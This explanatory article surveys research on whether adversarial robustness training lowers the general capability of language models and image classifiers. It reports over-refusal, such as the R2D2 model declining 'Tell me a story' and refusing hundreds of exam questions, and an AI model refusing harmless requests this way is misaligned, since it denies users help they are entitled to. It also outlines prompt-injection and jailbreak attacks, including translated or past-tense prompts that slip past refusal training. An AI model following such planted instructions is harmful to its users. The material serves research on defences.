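# Whether adversarial robustness training helps or harms the general capability of language models

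## What adversarial training is and how its effect on ability is measured

Adversarial training is a family of methods for making machine-learning models more resistant to attack. An adversary, which may be an optimisation procedure, a person or another model, picks inputs that the current model handles badly, and the model then trains on them. These methods grew out of work on image classifiers in the 2010s, when researchers found that changes too small for a person to see could make a classifier mislabel a picture with high confidence. Developers of language models now use versions of them to make chatbots refuse dangerous requests and to stop software agents from obeying instructions planted in a web page or an email.

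Studies disagree about how adversarial training affects a model's ordinary abilities. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained an image classifier that labelled 87.3% of unaltered test pictures correctly, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. For text, Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, found that models did better on ordinary examples after training on perturbed word representations. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) used an established method to train the chat model Llama-3-8B against harmful requests. Its score on a broad exam went from 63.8% to 63.7%, but the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests it answered fell from 66.0% to 46.4%.

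The three teams trained their models to do different things and measured different kinds of ability, so their results conflict less than they seem to.

### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a single optimisation problem, and most later work starts from it:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $x$ is an input drawn from the data $D$, and $y$ is the correct answer. $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The perturbation $\delta$ is a change to the input, and $S$ is the set of changes the adversary may make, such as shifting every pixel by no more than a small amount. The inner step holds the weights fixed and searches for the allowed change that raises the loss most. The outer step then adjusts the weights to lower the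 loss on the altered input. Ordinary training is the special case where $S$ contains only $\delta = 0$.

For example, a classifier with two inputs might compute the score $2x_1 - x_2$ and answer "yes" when the score is positive. The example (1, 0.5), whose right answer is "yes", scores 1.5. The adversary can shift $x_1$ and $x_2$ by up to 0.25 each. The inner step finds the most damaging shift, which lowers $x_1$ and raises $x_2$ to give (0.75, 0.75) and a score of 0.75. This raises the usual logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-\text{score}})$ for a "yes" example, from 0.20 to 0.39. The outer step then updates the weights to reduce that loss. One gradient step of size 1 on the altered example moves them from 2 and −1 to about 2.24 and −0.76, which raises the worst-case score to 1.11. The adversary then repeats the inner step against the new weights.

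In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) derived the exact answer to the inner step for a linear classifier like this one. If the adversary can shift each input by up to $\epsilon$, the worst shift lowers the score by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which gets large when there are many inputs. Their classifier for telling handwritten 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits, and 99% once the adversary could shift each pixel by a quarter of its range. They also saw how training against such shifts could raise or lower ordinary accuracy. The penalty from the worst shift fades once a model classifies its training examples correctly and confidently, but it makes a model that already fits its data poorly fit it worse.

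Deep networks have no such formula, so Mądry and colleagues approximate the inner step by taking several small steps in the direction that raises the loss, pulling the perturbation back whenever it leaves the allowed set. Text is harder to perturb because words can't be changed by small numerical amounts. Researchers can either search for words to substitute or add, or perturb the embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents each token (a word or piece of a word). In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) report that a leading word-level search needs 2,570 passes through the model to produce one adversarial example, compared with 20 for their own embedding method.

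### Three practices under one name

In the original form of adversarial training, an adversary perturbs the input or the model's internal representation of it, while the right answer stays the same. A perturbed picture of a cat still shows a cat, and the model is trained to keep classifying it as one. Most work on image classifiers and early text classifiers takes this form, including the experiments by Altinisik and colleagues on judging whether a review is favourable.

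Training a chat model to withstand harmful requests uses the same method for a different goal. Hu and colleagues explain that a classifier should keep its label when the input changes slightly, whereas a chat model should avoid harmful output whatever the prompt. So the adversary looks for a perturbation that makes a particular harmful reply likely, and the outer step makes that reply less likely and a refusal more likely. Because this objective doesn't reward usefulness, a model could satisfy it perfectly by refusing everything, and models trained on it alone do drift toward that. The standard remedy is to mix ordinary conversations, called a retain set, into the training. Xhonneux and colleagues train directly on those conversations in one of their two methods, while Hu and colleagues penalise the model for departing from its original predictions on them.

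Adversarial training is also used to defend against prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or tool result are meant to divert a model from its user's task. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini to put its operator's instructions above conflicting ones from less trusted sources. A second model writes a conflicting instruction, tests it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini, and revises it, up to a fixed number of attempts. A short program checks whether each reply followed the higher-ranking instruction, and reinforcement learning rewards the replies that did. This method keeps the inner and outer steps, but the "perturbation" is now any text the attacking model can write.

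The remaining practice, training on adversarially mined data, often involves no perturbation. People or programs collect examples that a current model gets wrong, someone establishes the right answers, and the examples go into the training set. Goodfellow and colleagues compared adversarial training to active learning, in which a model requests labels for chosen new examples, except that a rule copies the label of the nearest known example instead of a human supplying one. A human answer to a new question may well add facts about the world, which a copied label on a perturbed picture does not. There is therefore more reason to expect gains from mined data, but those gains are harder to credit to the adversary, because extra data of any sort might have helped.

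### The yardsticks

Attack success rate is the share of attacks that get the unwanted output, so a lower rate means a more robust model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of these rates do not support the conclusions drawn from them. The rate depends on which harmful requests the testers chose, who or what judged success, and how many tries the attacker got. For example, Hu and colleagues report a rate of 39% for one well-known automated attack against undefended Llama-3-8B, while Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, report 19.7%. Hu and colleagues counted a success if any candidate prompt from the search worked, which raises the rate. Sheshadri and colleagues add that in some cases most of the successes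 their automatic grader found may be false alarms. Rates are safest to compare within one study. Even there, a low rate is better evidence of robustness when the attack is adaptive, meaning designed against the particular defence.

Exams measure clean performance, the score on inputs that no adversary has altered. MMLU covers 57 subjects, ARC has school science questions divided into ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, and GPQA has much harder, graduate-level science questions. All three test knowledge and reasoning through multiple-choice questions with one correct answer.

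A chat win rate is the share of comparisons in which a model's reply is judged better than a fixed rival model's. It reflects abilities that an exam misses, such as following instructions well, but a reply's style can also affect it. After the training that Guo and colleagues describe, GPT-5-Mini's score on GPQA Diamond stayed at 83%, while its win rate against an older OpenAI model, o1, fell from 71% to 66%.

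*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measures over-refusal, in which a model declines harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. It contains 250 safe prompts, such as "How can I build a weapon in Minecraft?", and 200 unsafe ones to catch models that comply with everything. Its rules count any direct attempt at an answer as compliance, however inaccurate. XSTest therefore measures willingness to answer, and a lower score is not evidence that a model knows less.

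### Capability cost and the matched control

The reduction in capability from adversarial training is how much worse the model performs on clean inputs than a matched control trained without attacks. The control starts from the same model and uses the same amount of data and computing power. Comparing the model's scores before and after adversarial training doesn't isolate the effect of the attacks, because any further training shifts a model's scores.

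Xhonneux and colleagues ran something close to this on two small chat models, Google's Gemma (2 billion parameters) and Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini. They trained each model with embedding attacks, then repeated the training without the attacks. The last column below is the difference between the two trained versions, in percentage points.

| Model and test | Before training | Trained with attacks | Trained without attacks | Effect of the adversary |
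|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, ARC-Easy | 71.4 | 68.8 | 80.8 | −12.0 |
| Gemma, MMLU | 38.9 | 37.5 | 38.8 | −1.3 |
| Phi-3-Mini, ARC-Easy | 71.1 | 71.6 | 69.0 | +2.6 |
| Phi-3-Mini, MMLU | 69.4 | 67.2 | 65.3 | +1.9 |

After adversarial training, Gemma's ARC-Easy score is 2.6 points lower than before training, but 12 points lower than the control's. Phi-3-Mini's MMLU score is 2.2 points lower than before training, but 1.9 points higher than the control's. The figures have no error bars, so the smaller differences could be noise. The Gemma control's jump to 80.8 on ARC-Easy is also odd. Its training consisted of refusing harmful requests, which is very unlikely to have taught the model any science, so the jump probably reflects a change in how it ranks the answer options. Part of the 12-point gap may therefore reflect that change rather than a loss of ability.

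Computing power is the hardest thing to match, because the inner step uses so much of it. Sheshadri and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B plain refusal training and found its MMLU score almost unchanged, at 63.9% compared with 63.8% before. Adding adversaries that perturb the embeddings and inner layers brought the score down to 61.3%, averaged over three runs. That suggests the attacks lowered it by 2.6 points, but the adversarial version also used nine times the computing power in fine-tuning. A control with the same number of weight updates would isolate what the attacks do to the model, while one with the same total computing power would test whether the attacks were a better use of it than more ordinary training. For mined data, the equivalent control is an equal number of ordinary examples.

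### Ability lost and ability withheld

A model can do worse on a task because it has lost the ability or because it declines to use it. The user gets no answer either way, but the two causes have different remedies and different implications for whether robustness conflicts with capability.

Xhonneux and colleagues found that R2D2, a version of the open model Mistral-7B that an earlier team had trained against word-level attacks, withheld abilities it still had. It scored 61.7% on MMLU, slightly better than a comparable chat model without the defence, but answered only 42.5% of 40 harmless requests. It refused "Tell me a story" but complied when asked "Could you please tell me a story?" It refused harmless requests because their grammar resembled that of the harmful requests in its training data, which were mostly blunt commands.

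The refusals had not shown up in MMLU scores because testers usually run MMLU without the formatting that marks a text as a conversation, and a model trained to refuse in conversation may not refuse outside one. ARC cannot detect refusals at all, because it compares the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers, so the model cannot refuse. When Xhonneux and colleagues put 5,700 MMLU questions to R2D2 in chat format, it refused 308 of them. If they had counted those refusals as errors, the score would have dropped by about three points even though the model had lost no knowledge. One of the models they had trained with their own method refused 217.

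Rewording a request or changing its format will reveal a refusal, but when a model tries and fails, brief retraining is a better test of whether it has lost the ability. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) taught a model facts about 100,000 invented people and then started training it on a new set of people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on questions about the first group fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. They then briefly retrained it on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100%, and it still reached 96% when they ran the same test at the end of the new training. The model could not have relearned the tested answers from the retraining, so it must have kept them.

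That experiment involved no adversary, and its invented biographies are very different from reasoning or conversation, but it does show that a model's score can collapse while its knowledge stays intact. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explained how this can happen in a similar setting. Training on new facts shifts the model's internal representations of all the old facts in one shared direction, which hides them without scrambling them. Removing a single direction from each weight update brought old facts back in a pretrained language model. They also found a slower erosion that truly damages facts, one by one, and undoing the shared shift helps less and less as this damage builds up.

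## Mathematical arguments for and against a necessary cost

If robustness and accuracy conflict in principle, better training methods can reduce the loss of capability only so far. Otherwise, the loss comes from the methods, the models or the amount of data, and it may go away. Theorists have proved results on both sides, mostly about classifiers. These results differ mainly in their assumptions about the data. They compare clean accuracy with robust accuracy, the share of inputs a classifier still gets right after the worst perturbation the adversary may make.

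### A task in which robustness must cost accuracy

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes an artificial task in which accuracy and robustness unavoidably conflict. Each example belongs to class $y=+1$ or $y=-1$ with equal probability. It has one strong feature, which equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. It also has $d$ weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small.

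When $p=0.95$, $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$, the sign of a single weak feature matches the class only about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03 in the right direction and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature alone. A classifier trained only for accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features.

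Now let the adversary move every feature by up to $2\eta$, or 0.06. Shifting each weak feature that far toward the wrong class turns the average's mean from +0.03 to −0.03, and the averaging classifier is now wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong feature sits at +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 can't change its sign. Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier of any kind escapes the problem. If its clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, then

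$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

The proof pairs attacked examples with clean ones. Once the adversary has reversed the weak features, an example whose strong feature is right looks exactly like a clean example of the opposite class whose strong feature is wrong, so a classifier that gets one right must get the other wrong. Suppose a classifier is 99% accurate on clean examples. Its robust accuracy is highest if all its errors fall among the 5% of clean examples whose strong feature is wrong. It then misclassifies a fifth of those, and so correctly classifies a fifth of the attacked examples paired with them. These make up 95% of attacked examples, and it gets the rest wrong, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%. At 96% clean accuracy, the maximum is 76%.

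A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack. Its clean accuracy is almost five points lower than the averaging classifier's, and no amount of data would close the gap. However, the cap disappears if the strong feature is always right, and it doesn't apply to weaker attacks. If the adversary could move each feature by only 0.01, the averaging classifier would have 99.9% clean accuracy and 97.7% robust accuracy.

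The same conflict appears in less contrived settings. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, studied a simplified transformer, the type of network behind language models, that learns a two-class task from labelled examples in its prompt. The inputs of each class scatter around a mean $\mu$ with covariance $\Sigma$, which measures how noisy the features are. For clean inputs, the best rule weights the features by $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, so a faint feature can carry great weight if it has very little noise. When an adversary can perturb the inputs up to a limited total size, the best rule is $(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu$, where $\tau$ grows with the limit. Adding $\tau$ treats every feature as noisier than it is, which takes the most weight away from faint features with little noise.

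For example, let one feature have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and another mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.1. The ordinary rule is right 99.9% of the time on clean inputs, but only about 6% of the time when an adversary can shift inputs by up to 0.5. The robust rule is right 89% of the time on clean inputs and 73% under attack. If both features were equally noisy, the two rules would be the same and robustness would not reduce clean accuracy. When the noise differs, Kumano proved that adversarial pretraining can lower clean accuracy even with unlimited data.

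### Right answers too close to the boundary

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separated the two ways in which a classifier can fail under attack:

$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

The natural error $R_{\text{nat}}$ is the share of inputs the classifier gets wrong without an adversary. The boundary error $R_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share it gets right but that an allowed perturbation can push across its decision boundary. The averaging classifier above has a natural error of 0.1% and a boundary error of 99.7%.

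This equation holds for every classifier but does not imply a conflict, because both errors can be zero on some data. Zhang and colleagues gave an example in which they can't both be zero. The line from 0 to 1 is divided into strips of width $\epsilon$ that alternate between two classes, and the adversary can move a point by up to $\epsilon$. A classifier that labels every strip correctly has no natural error, but its robust error is 100% because the adversary can push every point across a boundary. A classifier that always predicts the same class is wrong half the time, with or without an attack, and no classifier has a lower robust error.

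They built a training method, TRADES, on the same split. It minimises

$$\phi\big(f(x)\,y\big) + \max_{x'}\,\phi\big(f(x)f(x')/\lambda\big)$$

averaged over the data. Here $f(x)$ is the classifier's score, $x'$ is a perturbed version of $x$, and $\phi$ is a loss that falls as its argument rises. The first term rewards correct answers on clean inputs. The second penalises the classifier when its answer on $x'$ departs from its own answer on $x$, whatever the true label. In the strip example, a very large $\lambda$ leads to the accurate, fragile classifier and a very small one to the constant answer. TRADES therefore lets a developer choose how much accuracy to give up, but the choice of $\lambda$ can't show whether some other classifier would do better on both counts.

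### Classes that lie far apart

In the strip example, the classes touch. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether real image classes also touch. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. For each training image, they found the nearest one with a different label. If the closest such pair is more than twice the allowed shift apart, the adversary can't turn both into the same image.

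| Dataset | Usual allowed shift | Twice that shift | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet (animals) | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 |

The distances leave out a handful of duplicates and very noisy images. Test images lay even further from training images of other classes.

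Yang and colleagues then proved that such separation guarantees the existence of a classifier with perfect clean and robust accuracy. This classifier assigns each input to the class with the closest member. If different classes are at least $2r$ apart, an image shifted by less than $r$ stays within $r$ of its own class and more than $r$ from any other. The guarantee doesn't cover Tsipras and colleagues' task, because its normally distributed noise is unbounded and so its classes overlap. Their theorem also requires a shift of at least $2\eta$, and Yang and colleagues argue that typical image attacks are small relative to the gap between classes.

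This is a good reply to the claim that image classifiers must lose accuracy to become robust, but it leaves two gaps. The measurements cover finite, curated datasets, in which ambiguous images are rare, and Yang and colleagues concede that real tasks may be much messier. The ideal classifier also compares an input with every possible member of each class, which no training set contains. Tsipras and colleagues had already argued that even where a perfect classifier exists, models may get their accuracy from fragile features that robust training stops them from using. They added that people, who are usually cited as proof that robustness and accuracy are compatible, score below the best models on some benchmarks.

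### Learning from too few examples

A robust and accurate classifier can exist even when there is too little data to learn it. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this for two classes that form round clouds of points in $d$ dimensions, centred on $\theta$ and $-\theta$. Even when the noise in each feature is large, a learner can reach 99% clean accuracy by using a single example as its weights. Under attack, however, any learning algorithm given fewer than about $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples does hardly better than one that always gives the same answer. About $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ examples are enough to learn a robust classifier.

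Weights copied from one example contain that example's noise, which does more harm under attack than on a clean input. On a clean input, the noise in different features mostly cancels out. An adversary chooses the direction of each shift so that the effects all add up, which is why Goodfellow and colleagues' formula for the worst shift sums the sizes of all the weights.

Suppose there are 10,000 features, each with mean 1 and a standard deviation of 5. Weights from one example give more than 99.9% clean accuracy, but only about 50% robust accuracy when the adversary can shift each feature by 0.25. Averaging four examples halves the noise in the weights and raises robust accuracy above 99.9%. The number of examples needed for robust accuracy grows with the square root of the number of features.

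This theorem shows that robustness requires more data, but does not by itself show that clean accuracy must fall. How much more data is needed depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied a second task whose features take only the values +1 and −1. In that task, a classifier can round each input back to the nearest allowed value, which erases any small perturbation, so one example is again enough.

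Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) showed in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that limited data can also lower clean performance, even when every added example is labelled correctly and a perfect predictor exists. They analysed linear regression with more weights than examples, where the learner picks the smallest weights that fit the data.

Their simplest case has three features. The true output is the first feature plus the third, so the true weights are (1, 0, 1). The learner picks the smallest weights that fit its training data. From the single example (0, 0, 1), whose output is 1, it gets the weights (0, 0, 1). Adding the example (1, 1, 0), whose output is also 1, changes them to (0.5, 0.5, 1). The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second, which was correct, is now wrong. If the second feature has a variance of 10 in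 ordinary inputs and the first a variance of 1, the average squared error rises from 1 to 2.75. The new example is accurate, but it fixes only the sum of the first two weights, and the learner divides that sum equally between them because doing so keeps the weights smallest.

The harm disappears when there is enough data to determine every weight. Consistent with this, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean accuracy between adversarial and ordinary training on CIFAR-10 narrowed as the training set grew. Tsipras and colleagues found, most clearly on handwritten digits, that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were few examples but lowered it when there were many. The datasets and attacks differed, and neither experiment can show what would happen with unlimited data.

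Raghunathan and colleagues also analysed a remedy called robust self-training, in which a normally trained model labels many new inputs and the robust model is trained to match those labels. They proved that, in noiseless linear regression, the robust model then loses no accuracy on ordinary inputs. The retain-set penalty that Hu and colleagues use for chat models works in much the same way, although the proof does not extend to it.

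### On and off the manifold

None of these theorems explains why adversarial training tends to lower accuracy in image classifiers but often leaves it unchanged or raises it in early text models. One proposed explanation is based on the shape of real data. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, but real photographs vary in far fewer independent ways. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, estimated the number at 9 to 32, depending on the method. Researchers call the thin region that real data occupies a manifold. On-manifold adversarial examples stay in this region and resemble real data, while off-manifold examples fall outside it, where the training data hardly constrains the model. Haldar and colleagues proved that, for two-layer networks trained without an adversary, the more dimensions the input has beyond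 those of the manifold, the smaller the off-manifold perturbation needed to fool the network.

Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training*, use this distinction to compare types of model. They start from a view in earlier research that training on off-manifold examples improves robustness, while training on on-manifold examples improves generalisation, meaning performance on new clean inputs. Adversarial training usually perturbs a model's first layer, and they argue that the type of model affects which kind of example this produces. In encoders such as BERT, which read a whole text and summarise it for a classifier, the perturbed examples tend to stay on the manifold. In image models, and in decoders such as Llama, which generate text one token at a time, they tend to leave it.

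To test this, Altinisik and colleagues recorded each layer's representations of real examples and found the main directions in which they varied. They then measured how much of each adversarial example those directions failed to reproduce. A large remainder indicates that the example is off the manifold. They also estimated how many independent directions the data occupied at each layer, using the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours, and divided that number by the layer's width. The two measures mostly agreed. Adversarial examples moved further off the manifold in the later layers of two encoders, but closer to it in the later layers of three image models and three decoders.

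Moving the attack to later layers of BERT increased robustness to word substitutions and left clean accuracy about the same. This result supports the link between off-manifold examples and robustness. It provides little evidence about the link between on-manifold examples and generalisation, because clean accuracy hardly changed.

The comparison between model types is weaker, because the attacks also differed. Altinisik and colleagues attacked encoders by swapping words for similar ones, which should keep a text natural, and decoders by appending an optimised string of characters, which usually reads as gibberish. They also estimated the decoders' manifold from one dataset but took the attacked prompts from another, made up of harmful requests, so some of those prompts might have looked off-manifold before the attack. In four of the six image models and decoders, the examples lay furthest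 off the manifold a few layers in, whereas the account predicts that this would happen at the first layer. Altinisik and colleagues suggest that an attack takes a few layers to affect the part of the representation they measured.

The account remains a conjecture for chat models. Altinisik and colleagues adversarially trained only one decoder, Llama-2-7B, to classify the sentiment of film reviews, and they did not test its general abilities. The account is also in tension with the definition that Haldar and colleagues use, under which a successful on-manifold attack tends to change the label a person would give the input. Training on such an example with its old label would teach the model a mistake, so on-manifold examples can help only if their labels are still right.

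### Whether the theorems reach chat models

In the classifier theorems, a model is scored on whether its answer survives a perturbation. Hu and colleagues define a different goal for chat models. They let $h(y)=1$ when a reply $y$ is harmful, and apply adversarial training to the part of natural language where $h(y)=1$. A prompt matters there only because it might trigger a harmful reply, so its meaning need not stay fixed. Ordinary questions with harmless answers are not in that distribution and enter the training only through the separate retain set.

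Tsipras and colleagues' proof does not carry over to training a model to refuse harmful requests. It relies on a task in which every clean example with a misleading strong feature looks the same as an attacked example that needs the opposite answer. A question about photosynthesis has no such counterpart. The theorem doesn't rule out a model that answers that question correctly and also refuses every request for help with a weapon, so it gives no reason to expect refusal training to lower exam scores.

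It does suggest a conflict over which requests to refuse. A toxicologist and a poisoner might ask the same question about a toxin. Phrasing, stated profession and apparent purpose help tell them apart in ordinary use, but an attacker can fake all three, much as the adversary reverses the weak features. A model that ignores these cues to avoid being fooled will turn away some toxicologists. The cost would then be over-refusal rather than lost knowledge, which fits Hu and colleagues' results for Llama-3-8B. This is only an analogy, though. None of these papers estimates anything like $p$ or $\eta$ for real prompts, and without an agreed distance between prompts, researchers can't check whether harmful and harmless requests are separated.

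Defence against prompt injection is closer to the classical setting, because the right behaviour stays the same when an attacker plants an instruction in a document. The perturbation can be large, since the attacker can write anything. But if the system reliably marks which text came from the user and which from the document, the model has a strong feature that the attacker can't change. This corresponds to $p=1$ in Tsipras and colleagues' task, where accuracy and robustness no longer conflict.

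*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves an impossibility result about wrappers, programs that rewrite a prompt before the model reads it. A wrapper can't simultaneously leave every safe prompt unchanged, make every output safe, and be continuous, meaning that similar prompts get similar rewrites. Suppose each prompt has a score for how unacceptable its output is, and counts as safe when the score is below a threshold. A gradual path from a safe prompt to an unsafe one passes through a prompt exactly at the threshold, which is not safe. The wrapper leaves every prompt below the threshold unchanged, so by continuity it must also leave this one unchanged, and the output is therefore unsafe.

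This proof assumes that the model, and therefore the scores, are fixed. Adversarial training changes the scores, and Bhatt and colleagues state that their result does not rule out safety through training. They also proved a version for finite sets of prompts, which is more realistic for text. In that version, a wrapper that makes everything safe must rewrite two different prompts in the same way. This could mean replacing a harmful prompt with a harmless one, without making the model worse for anyone who asks harmless questions.

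The arguments from limited data apply better to language models, because they don't assume that a small change to an input leaves its label the same. Hu and colleagues cite Schmidt and colleagues' result to help explain why adversarially trained chat models still comply with harmful requests that are translated or put in the past tense. To address this, Hu and colleagues use a second language model to generate many more prompts. They proved that if the generated prompts differ from real ones by at most $\varepsilon$ on average, measured as a difference in probability, the training objective differs from the true risk by at most $2M\varepsilon$, where $M$ is the largest possible loss. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is a fifth of the largest loss. The bound covers only the risk of harmful replies, so it doesn't show how the training affects general capability.

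Raghunathan and colleagues' mechanism is the most plausible explanation for any loss of ordinary ability. Training specifies how a chat model should respond to a limited set of harmful prompts, and the model's inductive biases determine how that behavior generalizes to other prompts. R2D2's refusal of harmless requests phrased as blunt commands looks like an example. If so, the loss is not inevitable, and adding harmless commands to the retain set should reduce it.

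## Experiments on image classifiers

If much of the capability loss from adversarial training comes from having too little data, the loss should shrink when researchers train on more. Image classifiers are the best place to check this, because researchers have trained hundreds of robust ones on the same few datasets and tested them against the same attacks.

### The cost on matched networks

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues maintain RobustBench, a public leaderboard that lists each model's clean and robust accuracy. They measure robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and lower the score if someone finds an adaptive attack that reduces accuracy further. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs, the adversary may shift every colour value by up to 8/255 of its range, or about 3%. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and larger photographs, the limit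 is 4/255.

| Test and limit | Network | Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-34-10 | Adversarial (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10 | Ordinary | 94.78 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10 | Adversarial, with unlabelled photographs (2019) | 89.69 | 59.53 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10 | Adversarial, with 20 million generated images (2023) | 92.44 | 67.31 |
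| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | Adversarial, with 300 million generated images (2024, best entry) | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 76.52 | 0 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-50 | Adversarial (2019) | 62.56 | 29.22 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-50 | Adversarial (2020) | 64.02 | 34.96 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L | Adversarial (2023, best entry) | 78.62 | 59.68 |

Mądry and colleagues' ordinarily trained control reached 95.2% accuracy on clean images, so adversarial training lowered their accuracy by about eight points. For WideResNet-28-10, the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training fell from 5.1 points in 2019 to 2.3 in 2023, even as robust accuracy rose. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 lost 14.0 points of clean accuracy in 2019 and 12.5 in 2020. The best ImageNet entry is more accurate on clean images than the ordinary ResNet-50, but it is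 a newer design with about eight times as many weights, and an ordinarily trained Swin-L would be more accurate than either.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from the leaderboard with published scores for undefended ones. When the architectures matched exactly, the robust models were on average 7.9 points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet, and 14.0 points less accurate on CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of pictures as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes. These averages include many early models, so they overstate the accuracy lost with the best current methods.

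Bunzel retrained no models, and the measured loss of clean accuracy depends heavily on the choice of baseline. For WideResNet-28-10, Bunzel uses a published clean accuracy of 96.0%, whereas RobustBench lists 94.78%. The 2023 model loses 3.6 points relative to the first figure and 2.3 relative to the second. With a weaker adversary, the baseline even determines whether there is a loss. RobustBench also lists a WideResNet-28-10 trained against attacks that are limited in the total size of the change they make to an image. Spread evenly, that change would move each colour value by only about 2.3/255. This network scores 83.68% under attack and 95.16% on clean images, which is 0.4 points above the RobustBench baseline and 0.8 below Bunzel's. Neither baseline was trained on the generated images that the robust network used. A proper control would be trained on them too, and might reveal a larger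 loss.

Progress since 2024 has been slow. Bunzel found no model on the leaderboard from after that year. *Generalist++* (2025) describes a method that trains separate copies of a network on clean and attacked images and combines their weights. It raised a robust ResNet-50's clean accuracy on ImageNet from 64.02% to 65.48%, still 11 points below the ordinary network's, and its robust accuracy by 0.9 points. In one set of tests, the method in *Robust Alignment* (2026) beat the best of four earlier methods by less than 0.5% on both clean and robust accuracy. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still reports a modest loss of clean accuracy and calls it a common trade-off.

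### What narrowed the gap

In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) added 500,000 unlabelled photographs to CIFAR-10's 50,000 labelled ones. They used robust self-training, the remedy that Raghunathan and colleagues later analysed.

Two RobustBench entries from Gowal, Qin and colleagues' *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) show more clearly what the extra images contribute. Both are adversarially trained WideResNet-70-16 networks. The one trained without extra data scored 85.29% on clean images and 57.14% under attack, while the one trained with it scored 91.10% and 65.87%. The extra data therefore improved both kinds of accuracy, as one would expect if a shortage of data was causing much of the loss of accuracy.

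Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) replaced the extra photographs with synthetic images in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*. A diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into pictures, produced millions of new images for each class. It had learned only from CIFAR-10's training pictures, so it added no outside information about what cats or lorries look like. That makes the improvement more surprising than Carmon and colleagues'. The original pictures evidently contained enough information for better robust training, but a network trained directly on them could not extract it.

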